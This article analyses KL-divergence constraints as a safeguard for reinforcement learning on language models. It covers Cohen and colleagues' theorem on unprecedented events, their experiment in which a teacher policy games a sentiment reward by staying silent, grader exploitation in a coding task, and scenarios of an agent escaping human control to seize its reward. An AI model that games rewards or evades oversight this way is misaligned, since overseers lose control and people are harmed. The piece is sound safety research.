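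Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect on simulated walking and running tasks. They fixed the base policy's mean at a function that achieved 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the KL terms and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed. At even smaller variances, the gradients grew too large for the computer to represent.

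Their remedy was to replace the network with a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts the action in a new situation from its similarity to recorded ones. When no recorded situation is similar, the model's variance returns to a high default. Given 25 demonstrations of a simulated hand unlatching and opening a door, the resulting agent reached a stable success rate of 90% on that task within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many.

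A further test shows that the variance itself made the difference. Several base policies shared the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own, and differed only in how they estimated variance. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With variances from ordinary networks, from groups of networks trained separately (ensembles), or from networks with random units switched off (dropout), it never succeeded more than 20% of the time. These variances had a floor of about 0.01, so keeping the variance from collapsing to zero is not enough. It also has to be larger in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The Gaussian process's variance takes more computation. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12.

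It is unclear how far this overconfidence carries over to language models, which choose among discrete tokens instead of predicting a Gaussian. Some evidence against it carrying over comes from Vassoyan and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits with written working, then used reinforcement learning on longer numbers. Mistakes clustered at a few tokens where the longer number required a step that was absent from the training data. The pre-trained model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, by 0.33 for N = 3 and 0.13 for N = 7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small model on a single task, but it did spread its probability where it lacked training data, as the uncertainty bonus requires.

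Vassoyan and colleagues then weakened the penalty at such tokens by multiplying each KL term by a power of the base model's certainty. A model pre-trained on seven digits learned eight-digit addition considerably better this way than with the standard penalty, which often pulled its predictions at the difficult tokens back to where they had started. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly adjusts the KL term's strength at each token according to the model's epistemic uncertainty, so that training can recover correct tokens to which the reference policy gives too little probability. In the Gaussian formula, such methods reduce λ where σ is large, and a smaller λ and a larger σ each increase the bonus.

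These methods improve learning for the same reason that a KL penalty can fail as a safeguard. Rudner and colleagues note that the penalty discourages exploration where the base policy's variance is low and encourages it where the variance is high. In their door task, the agent is rewarded for opening the door, as the researchers wanted, so its freedom away from the demonstrations lets it find good solutions that the experts never showed. The reward in the GPT-2 addition task likewise checks whether the sum is right. If the reward is only a proxy, the agent has the same freedom and uses it to pursue the proxy in situations that neither the demonstrations nor the designers' checks on the reward cover.

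An overconfident base model would not protect against this either. If the base model's σ on the unmarked track fell to 0.01, the bonus at λ = 0.1 would fall from 5 to 0.0005, and the vehicle would drive at almost exactly the speed that π₀ predicts. But that prediction isn't based on any driver's behaviour. If the prediction were 30 km/h too fast, the penalty would keep the vehicle at the wrong speed, and the agent would still gain 3 units of reward by turning onto the track.

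## The theorem on unprecedented events

In the examples so far, the base model's uncertainty was an assumption, such as a standard deviation of 10 km/h on the unmarked track. Cohen and colleagues instead derive it for an imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. They then calculate how much KL divergence a policy needs to abandon the demonstrators' behaviour for good and pursue reward. Their Theorem 1, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, puts an upper limit on that amount whenever something happens for the first time. The limit does not depend on how long the agent continues to act afterwards or on how safe the demonstrators were.

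### An imitator that considers every program

Besides Laplace's rule, Hutter considered a predictor based on *Solomonoff induction*. Its hypotheses are computer programs that read the sequence so far and give probabilities for the next item. A program may use random bits, so the hypotheses include demonstrators whose behaviour varies. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of that weight. As data arrive, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the data.

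*Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, is the length of the shortest program that specifies an object. It extends the measure used there for numbers to anything a program can specify. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that lists every flip. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant.

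In the formal setting, an agent's history is a sequence of alternating actions and observations. Trusted humans take the first k actions. Conditioned on the history up to that point, the Solomonoff predictor is a Bayesian imitator of those humans and serves as the base model π₀. A predictor of the same kind forecasts the observations, so the agent's world model allows for an equally wide range of possibilities. A utility function U assigns each complete history a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, U is the sum of the rewards in the agent's observations.

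An *event* E is any set of histories. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the histories in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The event is unprecedented if no earlier part of the history belongs to the set. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that determines, for any history, whether the event has just happened.

### What the theorem states

Suppose E happens for the first time after a history h. Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve from then on, according to the agent's model of the world. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below V*, there is a policy π with an expected utility above v and

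KL(π||π₀) < Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d.

The divergence covers the whole remaining lifetime. ξ(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and the product v·ξ(h) determines when a search procedure stops. The constant d is the length of some fixed code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. The value of d is the same for every utility function, event and lifetime.

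A KL budget of Δ · ln 2 nats or more therefore cannot prevent the agent from earning near-maximal reward. The theorem does not show that a smaller budget is safe, because a policy with lower KL divergence from the base model may also earn near-maximal reward.

### The proof, using twin programs

For any program s that predicts the demonstrator, we can write a longer program, its twin, that checks whether E has happened. The twin runs s until E happens, then searches for a policy with value greater than v and predicts that policy's actions.

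The twin contains all of s's code, plus at most Δ bits for recognising E, computing U, stopping the search and combining these parts. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.

Before E happens, s and its twin make the same predictions, so every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor. The ratio between their weights therefore stays constant, regardless of how long the record is or how careful the demonstrators were. Since every program has a twin, the twins together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight when E occurs.

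From then on, all the twins predict the same reward-seeking policy π. The imitator averages over all programs, so it assigns any future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π assigns it. The log ratio of π's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most Δ · ln 2 for every sequence, however long, and so is the average of that log ratio, the KL divergence. Because this bound holds for each sequence, capping the log ratio in every episode would not prevent the switch either.

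If Δ is 20 bits, the twins hold about one millionth of the weight, and the policy needs at most 13.9 nats for all its remaining actions. Over a million actions, that averages at most 0.000014 nats per action.

The next table shows how the 13.9 nats are used when the original programs give a probability of 1% to each reward-seeking action.

| Action after E | Nats used | Total so far | Weight on the twins afterwards |
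|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 2nd | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.9% |
| 3rd | 3.9 | 13.1 | 49% |
| 4th | 0.7 | 13.9 | 99% |
| 5th | 0.01 | 13.9 | 99.99% |

After four actions, the imitator assigns nearly all its probability to a demonstrator who pursues reward after E, so further reward-seeking adds almost no divergence. As with the repeated deletions, the imitator updates its probabilities about the demonstrator based on the trained policy's actions. If it didn't, each action would add 4.6 nats, and a hundred actions would add 460.

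The 2024 text of the paper prints the bound as Δ / log 2, but the proof gives Δ · ln 2. The appendix shows that the imitator's probability for any sequence exceeds 2^(−Δ) times the policy's probability, and the natural logarithm of 2^(−Δ) is −Δ · ln 2. If "log" means the natural logarithm, the printed formula gives 28.9 nats for Δ = 20 bits, while the proof gives 13.9. The printed bound is still true, but about twice as large as necessary.

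The switch incurs a one-time KL penalty of λ · Δ · ln 2, in units of reward. With λ = 0.1 and Δ = 20, the penalty is 1.39. If rewards add up over time and the switch earns an extra 0.01 per step, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 139 steps. A fixed λ therefore restrains a long-lived agent less than a short-lived one.

### How new an event has to be

The twins need a moment that a short program can identify, such as the first occurrence of a simple event. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, measure novelty by *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the present moment. A program that halts at the nth occurrence of E needs a test for E and the number n. Specifying n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n+1) bits, plus a constant.

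The same trick could be applied to the twins in Theorem 1. A twin that changes its behaviour at the thousandth occurrence of E needs about 17 more bits than one that changes at the first, which adds 11.5 nats. A switch is therefore also possible at a familiar event, but it takes more nats, and the number rises slowly with the number of earlier occurrences.

Moments that require very few nats are rare, however. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping coins. The program has some chance of halting at each moment of a given history, and these chances add up to at most 1 because a program halts at most once. So at most 22,026 moments can have a chance of 1 in 22,026 or more, which corresponds to 10 nats. In a life of a billion steps, the agent would meet such a moment less than once in 45,000 steps on average, although it needs only one.

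Ebtekar and Cohen use the same open-mindedness to make an agent cautious. Their agent's model of the world allows for rewards far below any it has received, so after a novel event the agent cannot rule out a disaster, and a trusted mentor takes over. Their design discourages novelty because the agent is open-minded about what the world will do next, whereas a KL constraint is weakened by open-mindedness about what the demonstrator would do.

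### Why more data barely raises the safe budget

A larger record makes the Bayesian imitator a better approximation of the demonstrators, but Theorem 1 gives designers little reason to allow a larger budget as a result. More data affects the bound mainly by raising K(E), because the simplest events tend to have happened already. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one from your second month of life. The recent one is probably more complicated, but perhaps not by much.

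Proposition 2 shows that, as time t passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of t, the logarithm of that logarithm, and any further repetition of the logarithm.

The proof uses the event "exactly T steps have passed", which happens once in any environment and has complexity within a constant of K(T). The proof then depends on how slowly the smallest K(T) among all numbers T ≥ t grows as t increases. This minimum tends to infinity because, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains, only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so they can specify only finitely many numbers. But *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) shows that no unbounded computable function can stay below K. If one did, a very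 short program could search for the first number where that function exceeds a billion. That number would have a complexity above a billion bits, which contradicts the fact that a very short program can find it.

Proposition 2 has a practical weakness. The simplest number above t may be enormous, since short programs can specify towers of exponents, and the agent may stop running before then. A more useful case is the next power of two, which is at most twice the elapsed time. The table uses Ebtekar and Cohen's formula for the length of a number and leaves out constants.

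| Steps in the record | Bits to specify a typical moment soon afterwards | Bits to specify the next power of two | Nats for the next power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 29 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 trillion | 50 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| 1 trillion trillion | 92 | 11.7 | 8.1 |

Making a million-step record a million times longer thus adds about one nat, and doing so again adds one more. But an agent whose life is far shorter than the record usually won't reach a step whose number is a power of two, so it would have to rely on something new in the content of its observations, such as an unfamiliar file format.

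Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is good evidence that new situations will keep arising, but weaker evidence about the theorem's bound, which depends on the fewest bits needed to describe those conditions, a quantity nobody has measured.

### How large the bound would be in practice

A Δ of 20 bits makes the arithmetic easy but is probably far too low, because the fixed code has to include a general method of planning, and even a compact one could plausibly take a few hundred bits. If Δ were 300 bits, the limit would be 208 nats, ten times the larger budget in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

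This is less reassuring for two reasons. The bound assumes that a twin needs entirely new code for planning, but a program that predicts people well probably already contains such code, which its twin could reuse. Also, developers who constrain divergence per token allow the total to grow the longer the agent runs. At an average of 0.04 nats per token, the total reaches 208 nats after 5,200 tokens.

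The term K(U) is small if the agent observes its rewards, since adding them up takes little code. The agent's actions can still be intricate, just as a short program that plays chess by exhaustive search can make moves that are hard to foresee. In this sense, reward-seeking is simple for any utility function with a short description.

In language-model training, the reward often comes from a reward model, and the score does not appear in the text the policy reads. A twin would then have to include some description of the reward model. For a network with a billion parameters, this description could take billions of bits, which would make the bound useless. The danger remains, because a simple behaviour can earn a high score even when the scoring rule is complex. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model experiment found such a behaviour, and therefore does not confirm that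 reward-maximising policies are simple in general.

The least intuitive term is K(v·ξ(h)). The twin estimates a policy's value multiplied by ξ(h) by running programs for longer and longer, so its estimates can only rise towards the true figure. It therefore needs the product v·ξ(h) as a threshold for deciding when a policy is good enough. Cohen and colleagues note that v can be any number below V*, so one can choose it to make the product simple, though this may reduce the reward. Any simple pattern in how well the base model has predicted the history would shorten the product's description further.

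A rough calculation suggests that this term is manageable. If the record contains a trillion bits of information, ξ(h) is around 2 to the power of minus a trillion. Specifying that exponent takes about 50 bits, and getting within 1% of the best value takes about 7 more, for a total of about 40 nats. If the record contains ten times as much information, the total rises by about 2.5 nats. Cohen and colleagues write that a longer record changes only K(E), which overlooks this possible growth. But the growth is logarithmic, close to the 2.3 nats that a tenfold increase in data adds under Laplace's rule, so it does not support the idea that a larger record permits a much larger budget.

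### Whether near-maximal reward is harmful

Theorem 1 shows that a policy can achieve nearly the maximum value. The danger comes from a further assumption by Cohen and colleagues, who consider settings where any such policy is unacceptably risky. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on neglected goals and work by Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had earlier argued that making high long-term reward nearly certain requires extensive control over anything that could damage the agent, including people.

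In the main scenario, an agent acting in the real world can get maximal reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward to the highest value at every later step. Cohen and colleagues assume that only unsafe strategies like this can secure near-maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to recognise them. If both assumptions hold, a budget above the bound permits a catastrophe.

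The assumption is false for many ordinary tasks. If an agent can earn the maximum reward by adding numbers correctly, its designers want it to do that, and a constraint that permits it is working well. When safe and unsafe policies both earn nearly the maximum, the theorem is no reason to expect the unsafe one. The argument is most persuasive for long-lived agents that can influence how their rewards reach them.

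The expected utility in the theorem also comes from the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong after a novel event. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent may then optimise for a world that differs from the real one, or that the reward may no longer match what the designers intended. An agent with a mistaken model might well fail to get its reward, but its actions could still be unsafe.

### Whether the agent can find the policy and wait for the event

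Theorem 1 establishes that the policy exists. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited computing time, an algorithm can approach the best policy within a given limit on divergence from the base model. The algorithm works through all possible policies, lists those within the limit, and keeps refining its estimates of their value. Real training often fails to find good policies, as it did in the path-finding puzzles of Zhou and colleagues.

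A policy can wait for E without using any of its divergence budget. The divergence over a lifetime equals the divergence before E plus the expected divergence after it, so a policy that copies π₀ until E happens still has the whole budget for the switch. Cohen and colleagues add the condition that the task must not require urgent action. An agent that heavily discounts later rewards would lose by waiting, and an agent whose episode ends after a single reply may never encounter a suitable event.

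The agent may not have to wait if it can cause the event itself, for example by sending a kind of email that no demonstrator ever sent. If π₀ gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000, taking it uses 6.9 nats. With Δ = 20, the email and the switch together use at most 20.8 nats.

Ordinary training also gives the policy repeated chances to exploit an unprecedented event. In the formal setting, the agent has one life, and an event is unprecedented only once. Language models train over many separate episodes, usually with a fixed base model that carries nothing over between them. An event missing from the base model's training data is therefore as new to it in the thousandth episode as in the first, so reinforcement learning can discover that departing from π₀ at that point adds little to the KL divergence. However, developers may notice the behaviour during training and correct the reward.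 If the event first occurred after deployment, they would have no such warning, but the policy would have to generalise from other novel events.

### Whether the ideal imitator tells us anything about real ones

The most serious objection is that no base model can perform Solomonoff induction, because the predictor is not computable. Sterkenburg (2026) describes a fundamental conflict between two computability requirements for a universal predictor, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified in a critique of Rudolf Carnap. Roughly, a predictor that runs on a computer cannot learn every pattern that a computer can produce, because another program could run the predictor and always output the symbol the predictor rated less likely. Any imitator that developers can build must therefore neglect some hypotheses, possibly including some of the twins.

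Sterkenburg notes that researchers nevertheless often use Solomonoff induction to help explain why deep learning works. Ebtekar and Cohen treat it as an idealisation of the preference for simple patterns in large neural networks. Cohen and colleagues cite talks in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues don't assume this, and they ran their experiment partly because results about ideal predictors may not hold in practice.

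Part of the idea still holds when computing time is limited. In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct an efficient predictor for any sequence that a randomised program can generate efficiently. Their result relies on an assumption about a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits how long programs may run. Language models do not learn by this algorithm, so the result shows only that very general prediction might be possible efficiently.

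The proof of Theorem 1 requires much less than full Solomonoff induction. For each serious hypothesis about the demonstrator, the imitator only has to keep some weight on a variant in which the demonstrator behaves differently after E. Large language models plausibly do something similar, because real documents often change abruptly, as when an article ends and an advertisement begins, and a model has to allow for such changes to predict text well.

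The imitator must also be able to predict the new behaviour, which is a harder requirement. A twin gives high probability to reward-maximising actions because it calculates what they are. If the trained policy plans better than the base model can, the base model will keep giving its actions low probability, and the divergence will keep growing after the switch instead of stopping at 13.9 nats. A weak base model may therefore provide some protection against sophisticated strategies that a strong one would not. It provides less protection against crude strategies, such as repeating a single action, because even a weak model can predict them after a few examples.

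This protection should shrink as base models improve. Cohen and colleagues show that computable predictors can come arbitrarily close to the ideal one given enough computing time, and that as they get closer, the constraint becomes weak after unprecedented events. They don't estimate how quickly this happens, and they say that current systems are not capable enough to show the predicted failure in full.

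The paper's main reply to the objection is that Solomonoff induction is "simply a formalism for unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning". If a safeguard fails when the base model reasons this way, developers should worry that it will fail as real systems become more careful and open-minded. This is a good argument that the risk grows as base models improve, because the imitator in the theorem makes no mistake that a better predictor would avoid. It keeps some weight on the twins because nothing in the record is evidence against them. But the argument gives little indication of how large the risk is, and the calculations above allow the bound to be well above the budgets that developers might choose.

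Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers who want to restrain a goal-directed agent should not try to make the base model an ideal Bayesian imitator. A less open-minded imitator is not necessarily better, since the overconfident networks of Rudner and colleagues also made poor base policies. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that withholds probability when its hypotheses disagree and asks the demonstrator for help.

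## The experiment with a language model in the role of a teacher

Theorem 1 concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a real language model as the base model. They tested whether training would produce a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out, even under a hard budget on total KL divergence. Training produced such a behaviour with budgets of both 10 and 20 nats.

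### A teacher rewarded for a cheerful student

The task is a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a freely available language model without chat training, writes the student's lines, and the trained policy writes the teacher's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, scores how positive the reply is, from 0 to 1. The teacher receives that score as reward, and late rewards count as much as early ones. The conversation ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

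Mixtral is also the base policy π₀, since it can predict what the teacher would write next. Its training minimises the same divergence from the data that a Bayesian imitator keeps small, although Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian.

The reward is a typical proxy. A student's cheerful answers are plausibly a sign of good teaching as long as the teacher behaves like an ordinary teacher, but few people would want the student's cheerfulness maximised.

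The part that learns is a single layer of weights, which takes Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusts Mixtral's scores for the 32,000 possible next tokens. An extra output sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token. The software blends the adjusted probabilities with Mixtral's own so that the divergence matches that amount, then deducts the log ratio of the token the policy chose from the budget. Cohen and colleagues trained this layer for 6 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 3 million steps.

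### Why a budget replaced the fixed penalty

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a constant KL penalty per token, but found no value that worked. The penalty became negligible compared with the reward once the agent discovered a strategy that scored high enough. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

Some invented but realistic numbers show why. Suppose 240 tokens remain after the opening lines and an ordinary exchange takes 60 tokens, so the student replies four times. Neutral replies earn 0.5 each, or 2 in total, and perfectly cheerful replies earn 1 each, or 4 in total. Suppose another strategy earns 15 in total but diverges from the base model by 20 nats. To make this strategy worse than neutral replies, the penalty must exceed 0.65 per nat. At that rate, going from neutral to perfectly cheerful replies is worthwhile only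 if it takes about 3 nats or less, so the penalty also blocks most of the improvement designers would want.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a coding task where the model could exploit the program that graded its answers. Without regularisation, the model did so 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. However, the trade-off may not apply to every regulariser. Another one trained the model under one prompt while keeping its responses under a default prompt close to the original ones. This cut the exploit rate almost to zero and preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

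A hard budget let Cohen and colleagues control the total divergence directly. But the exploit still increased the agent's reward, so an agent that could carry it out within the budget had an incentive to do so.

### Silence as the best strategy

The teachers learned to leave their lines empty. When the teacher's line is empty, the student's often is too, and DistilBERT gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. This is half the score of a delighted reply, but an empty exchange contains little more than the two speakers' labels, so many more exchanges fit into 256 tokens. In the invented example, if an empty exchange takes 10 tokens, 24 of them fit into the remaining 240 tokens and score 12 in total, three times as much as four perfectly cheerful replies.

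With a budget of 20 nats, the policy diverged enough near the start to establish mutual silence, then diverged very little after that. It also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. Most of the divergence for this change again occurred when the policy made the switch. Shortening each exchange from 10 tokens to 8 would raise the total reward from 12 to 15.

A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or make empty replies certain. The policy still used nearly the whole budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

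By a rough calculation, 30 silent replies would use 69 nats if Mixtral gave each one a probability of 10% regardless of the earlier replies. For them to fit within 20 nats, the probability must average about 51% per reply (a geometric mean). The earlier silences therefore acted as evidence that this teacher doesn't speak and raised the probability of further silence, much as a few reward-seeking actions shift the ideal imitator's weight to the twin programs in Theorem 1.

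The design probably made this easier. At the start of training, the policy's target was to use one sixteenth of its remaining budget on each token, which amounts to half the budget over the first 11 tokens and 96% over the first 50. Training could change this fraction, but the early concentration of divergence was partly built in. The silence also continued after most of the budget was gone. This result is more telling because the initial target doesn't explain it.

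The student was also unusually compliant. Cohen and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the model choose its most probable token almost every time. If one token has a probability of 60% and its only rival has 40%, this setting raises the odds in favor of the first from 1.5:1 to about 3,300:1. Once silence became slightly more likely than speech, the student would almost always be silent, whereas a real student would probably ask what was going on.

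### Longer conversations on the same budget

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, so the average divergence per token halved. One might expect the longer conversations to contain more oddities in total, but at the same or a lower rate.

With 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before. With 20 nats they became more frequent, even though the average divergence fell from 0.078 to 0.039 nats per token. This happened because a larger share of a longer conversation comes after the switch. If it takes the first 60 tokens to establish the silence, 77% of a 256-token transcript follows the new pattern, compared with 88% of a 512-token one.

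Average divergence per token can also mislead because a budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and a budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens both come to 0.039 nats per token, yet only the larger budget reliably establishes silence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people who fine-tune language models should think about total divergence instead of divergence per token. The experiment supports this advice for behaviours that sustain themselves once started. A behaviour that the base model continues to find improbable, such as an argument it cannot predict, would use more of the budget with every token, so the rate per token would matter more.

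### How much worse the teachers became

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, judged which teacher in each pair of transcripts was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy named first in each row, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
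| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Training made the teacher worse at both budgets, and more so at the larger one. The intervals are about as wide as expected from 300 pairs per comparison. They account for chance in which transcripts the judge saw, but not for bias in the judge or differences between training runs. A biased judge is a minor worry here, because a teacher who ignores the student is obviously a bad one. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic.

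### Whether real conversations contain such teachers

The experiment is meant to show that the trained policy is close to the base model but far from the people whom the base model imitates. It measures the policy's closeness to the base model, but the claim that the policy is far from those people rests on an argument.

Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that the teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If silent teachers are rarer than that, an always-silent policy diverges from the real process by more than 10 nats, while it diverges from Mixtral by at most 10.

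This is correct for a policy that is always silent, but the 10-nat policy was silent only some of the time. The formula for raising an event to a probability below 1 gives the frequency required for the argument to hold in that case. If 90% of the policy's conversations have a repeatedly silent teacher, such teachers must occur in fewer than about one in 96,000 real conversations. If only half do, the figure is one in 2 billion. For the 20-nat policy, which was silent more reliably, the divergence from the real process has to exceed 20 nats. Even if that policy is always silent, silent teachers must then occur in fewer than one in 485 million real conversations, and frequencies this low are hard to judge by intuition.

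The interpretation also depends on what counts as the real process. Mixtral learned to predict documents, and some documents, such as worksheets, templates and badly extracted web pages, contain dialogues with the speakers' words left blank. An empty line after a teacher's label might therefore be fairly common in the data. If so, some of the probability Mixtral assigns to silence is aleatoric, because it reflects real variation in documents, and the divergence from the data could be smaller than Cohen and colleagues suppose.

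The constraint failed to keep the policy close to the behaviour of a competent teacher, who would not behave like a blank worksheet. This is true whether Mixtral was uncertain about teachers or had learned accurately from documents that aren't about teachers. But only the first explanation supports the claim that the policy exploited epistemic uncertainty, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. Researchers could test this by searching the training data for blank dialogues, or by repeating the experiment with a base model trained only on transcripts of real lessons.

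### Parts of the theory that the experiment did not test

The evidence comes from one task, one opening transcript and few runs. Cohen and colleagues trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, which took about 25 days on two high-end graphics processors. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the question is what a well-optimised policy does, but one run in four still failed to find the exploit at that budget. They printed the first transcripts they looked at, though they say they might have chosen others if the first ones had been especially unusual.

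Mixtral was close to the state of the art when it was chosen for the experiment, but it is now old and weak. A stronger model might be more confident that teachers answer their students. But it might also recognise a pattern from fewer examples, which would reduce the divergence needed to establish silence. The experiment used only one base model, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

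The experiment also did not test whether reward-seeking is itself simple, the step in the argument that makes the theorem alarming. Silence is probably the best strategy for this reward, but it is simple because it involves saying nothing, not because it is optimal. If the best strategy had been an elaborate style of flattery, Mixtral might have kept giving it low probability, and the policy might have run out of budget. The silence also depends on how the reward adds up. If a neutral reply scored 0, as it would on a scale from −1 to 1, silence would earn no reward, and the agent would have had to look for another strategy.

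The policy also created the unusual context itself with its first few empty lines, so it didn't have to wait for an unprecedented event or move to a situation where the base model was less certain. Cohen and colleagues did observe that training under a KL constraint can amplify simple behaviours from an imitative model instead of behaviours typical of the demonstrators, and they suggest this partly explains overoptimisation.

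### The comparison with adversarial images

A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper compared the result with adversarial images, which researchers make by changing a picture slightly until a classifier gives the wrong answer. In both cases, an optimiser exploits flaws in a learned function while a constraint keeps the image or policy close to a normal starting point. The constraint limits the distance from the original picture in the case of images, and the KL divergence from a base model in this experiment.

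The comparison with adversarial images is useful but loose. The constraint on an adversarial image at least keeps it looking normal to a person, whereas the silent transcripts look strange at a glance. Neutral is also a sensible rating for an empty reply, so the classifier didn't really make an error. The mistake was adding up the ratings as though they measured good teaching.

The same commenter noted that processing an image at several scales can make a classifier harder to fool, and wondered whether it would help here to require that a transcript look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. The commenter suspected that strange, low-divergence transcripts would have strange summaries, but said someone would need to test this. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* gives a related intuition, that the KL term mainly keeps sentences natural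 and does little to constrain longer plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking.

Summarizing transcripts can't increase the divergence between them. If the policy's transcripts are within 20 nats of Mixtral's, their summaries are also within 20 nats of the summaries of Mixtral's. A second check on the summaries, against the same base model and with the same budget, therefore adds no constraint.

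A much smaller KL budget for summaries could help. Designers might allow 20 nats for the wording but only 0.1 nats for a summary that records whether the teacher was mostly silent. If Mixtral produces a mostly silent teacher once in 485 million conversations, the smaller budget limits the trained policy to doing so in about 0.7% of conversations, while leaving it 20 nats for its wording. But the designers would have to know which summaries matter, and KL constraints were attractive partly because they seemed to make such lists unnecessary. Another language model could write a general summary instead, but the designers would then depend on that summary to include whatever had gone wrong.

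### Related measurements from 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the teacher experiment by October 2026. The later paper by Ebtekar and Cohen develops a theoretical safeguard but does not repeat the experiment. Two studies of mathematical reasoning are relevant to the early concentration of divergence, although the reward in both is for correct answers.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On responses written by the trained models, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Training had mainly made certain openings more common. For Olmo-3-7B, the probability of opening with a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay" rose from 14% to 65%. For Qwen3-14B, the probability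 of a different opening rose from 4% to 58%. By the formula for events, these changes require a KL divergence of at least 0.7 and 1.2 nats, respectively.

When the researchers supplied the opening themselves, the untrained Olmo model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. The untrained model also matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued an opening that the trained model had written. The silent teacher works by the same mechanism, though here the result is benign. A few early tokens select a behaviour, which the base model then continues without further divergence.

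The same researchers found that a response's opening also affects safety. On 200 unsafe requests, the untrained Olmo model gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time after its reasoning opening and 42.4% of the time after a version of "Okay" with different spacing and punctuation. That test involved no reinforcement learning, but a policy rewarded for compliance would need to change only its first few tokens to gain most of the effect. Wang and colleagues found no opening that improved reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

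*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found a less regular pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence from the base model after training without any KL term, and more than 98% after a more conservative method. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, but individual responses also had isolated peaks throughout. Replacing a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices reduced accuracy to the base model's level. Long mathematical solutions therefore seem to need occasional corrections throughout, whereas a silent teacher needs hardly any once the pattern is established.

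## How strongly language models are held to their base model in current training

Cohen and colleagues used total KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their teacher experiment. Published training recipes seldom set a total. Those of 2025 and 2026 either apply a small penalty per nat or have no KL term towards the base model. Several openly documented models are now exceptions to Cohen and colleagues' 2024 statement that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularisation towards a purely predictive base policy.

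### Coefficients in published recipes

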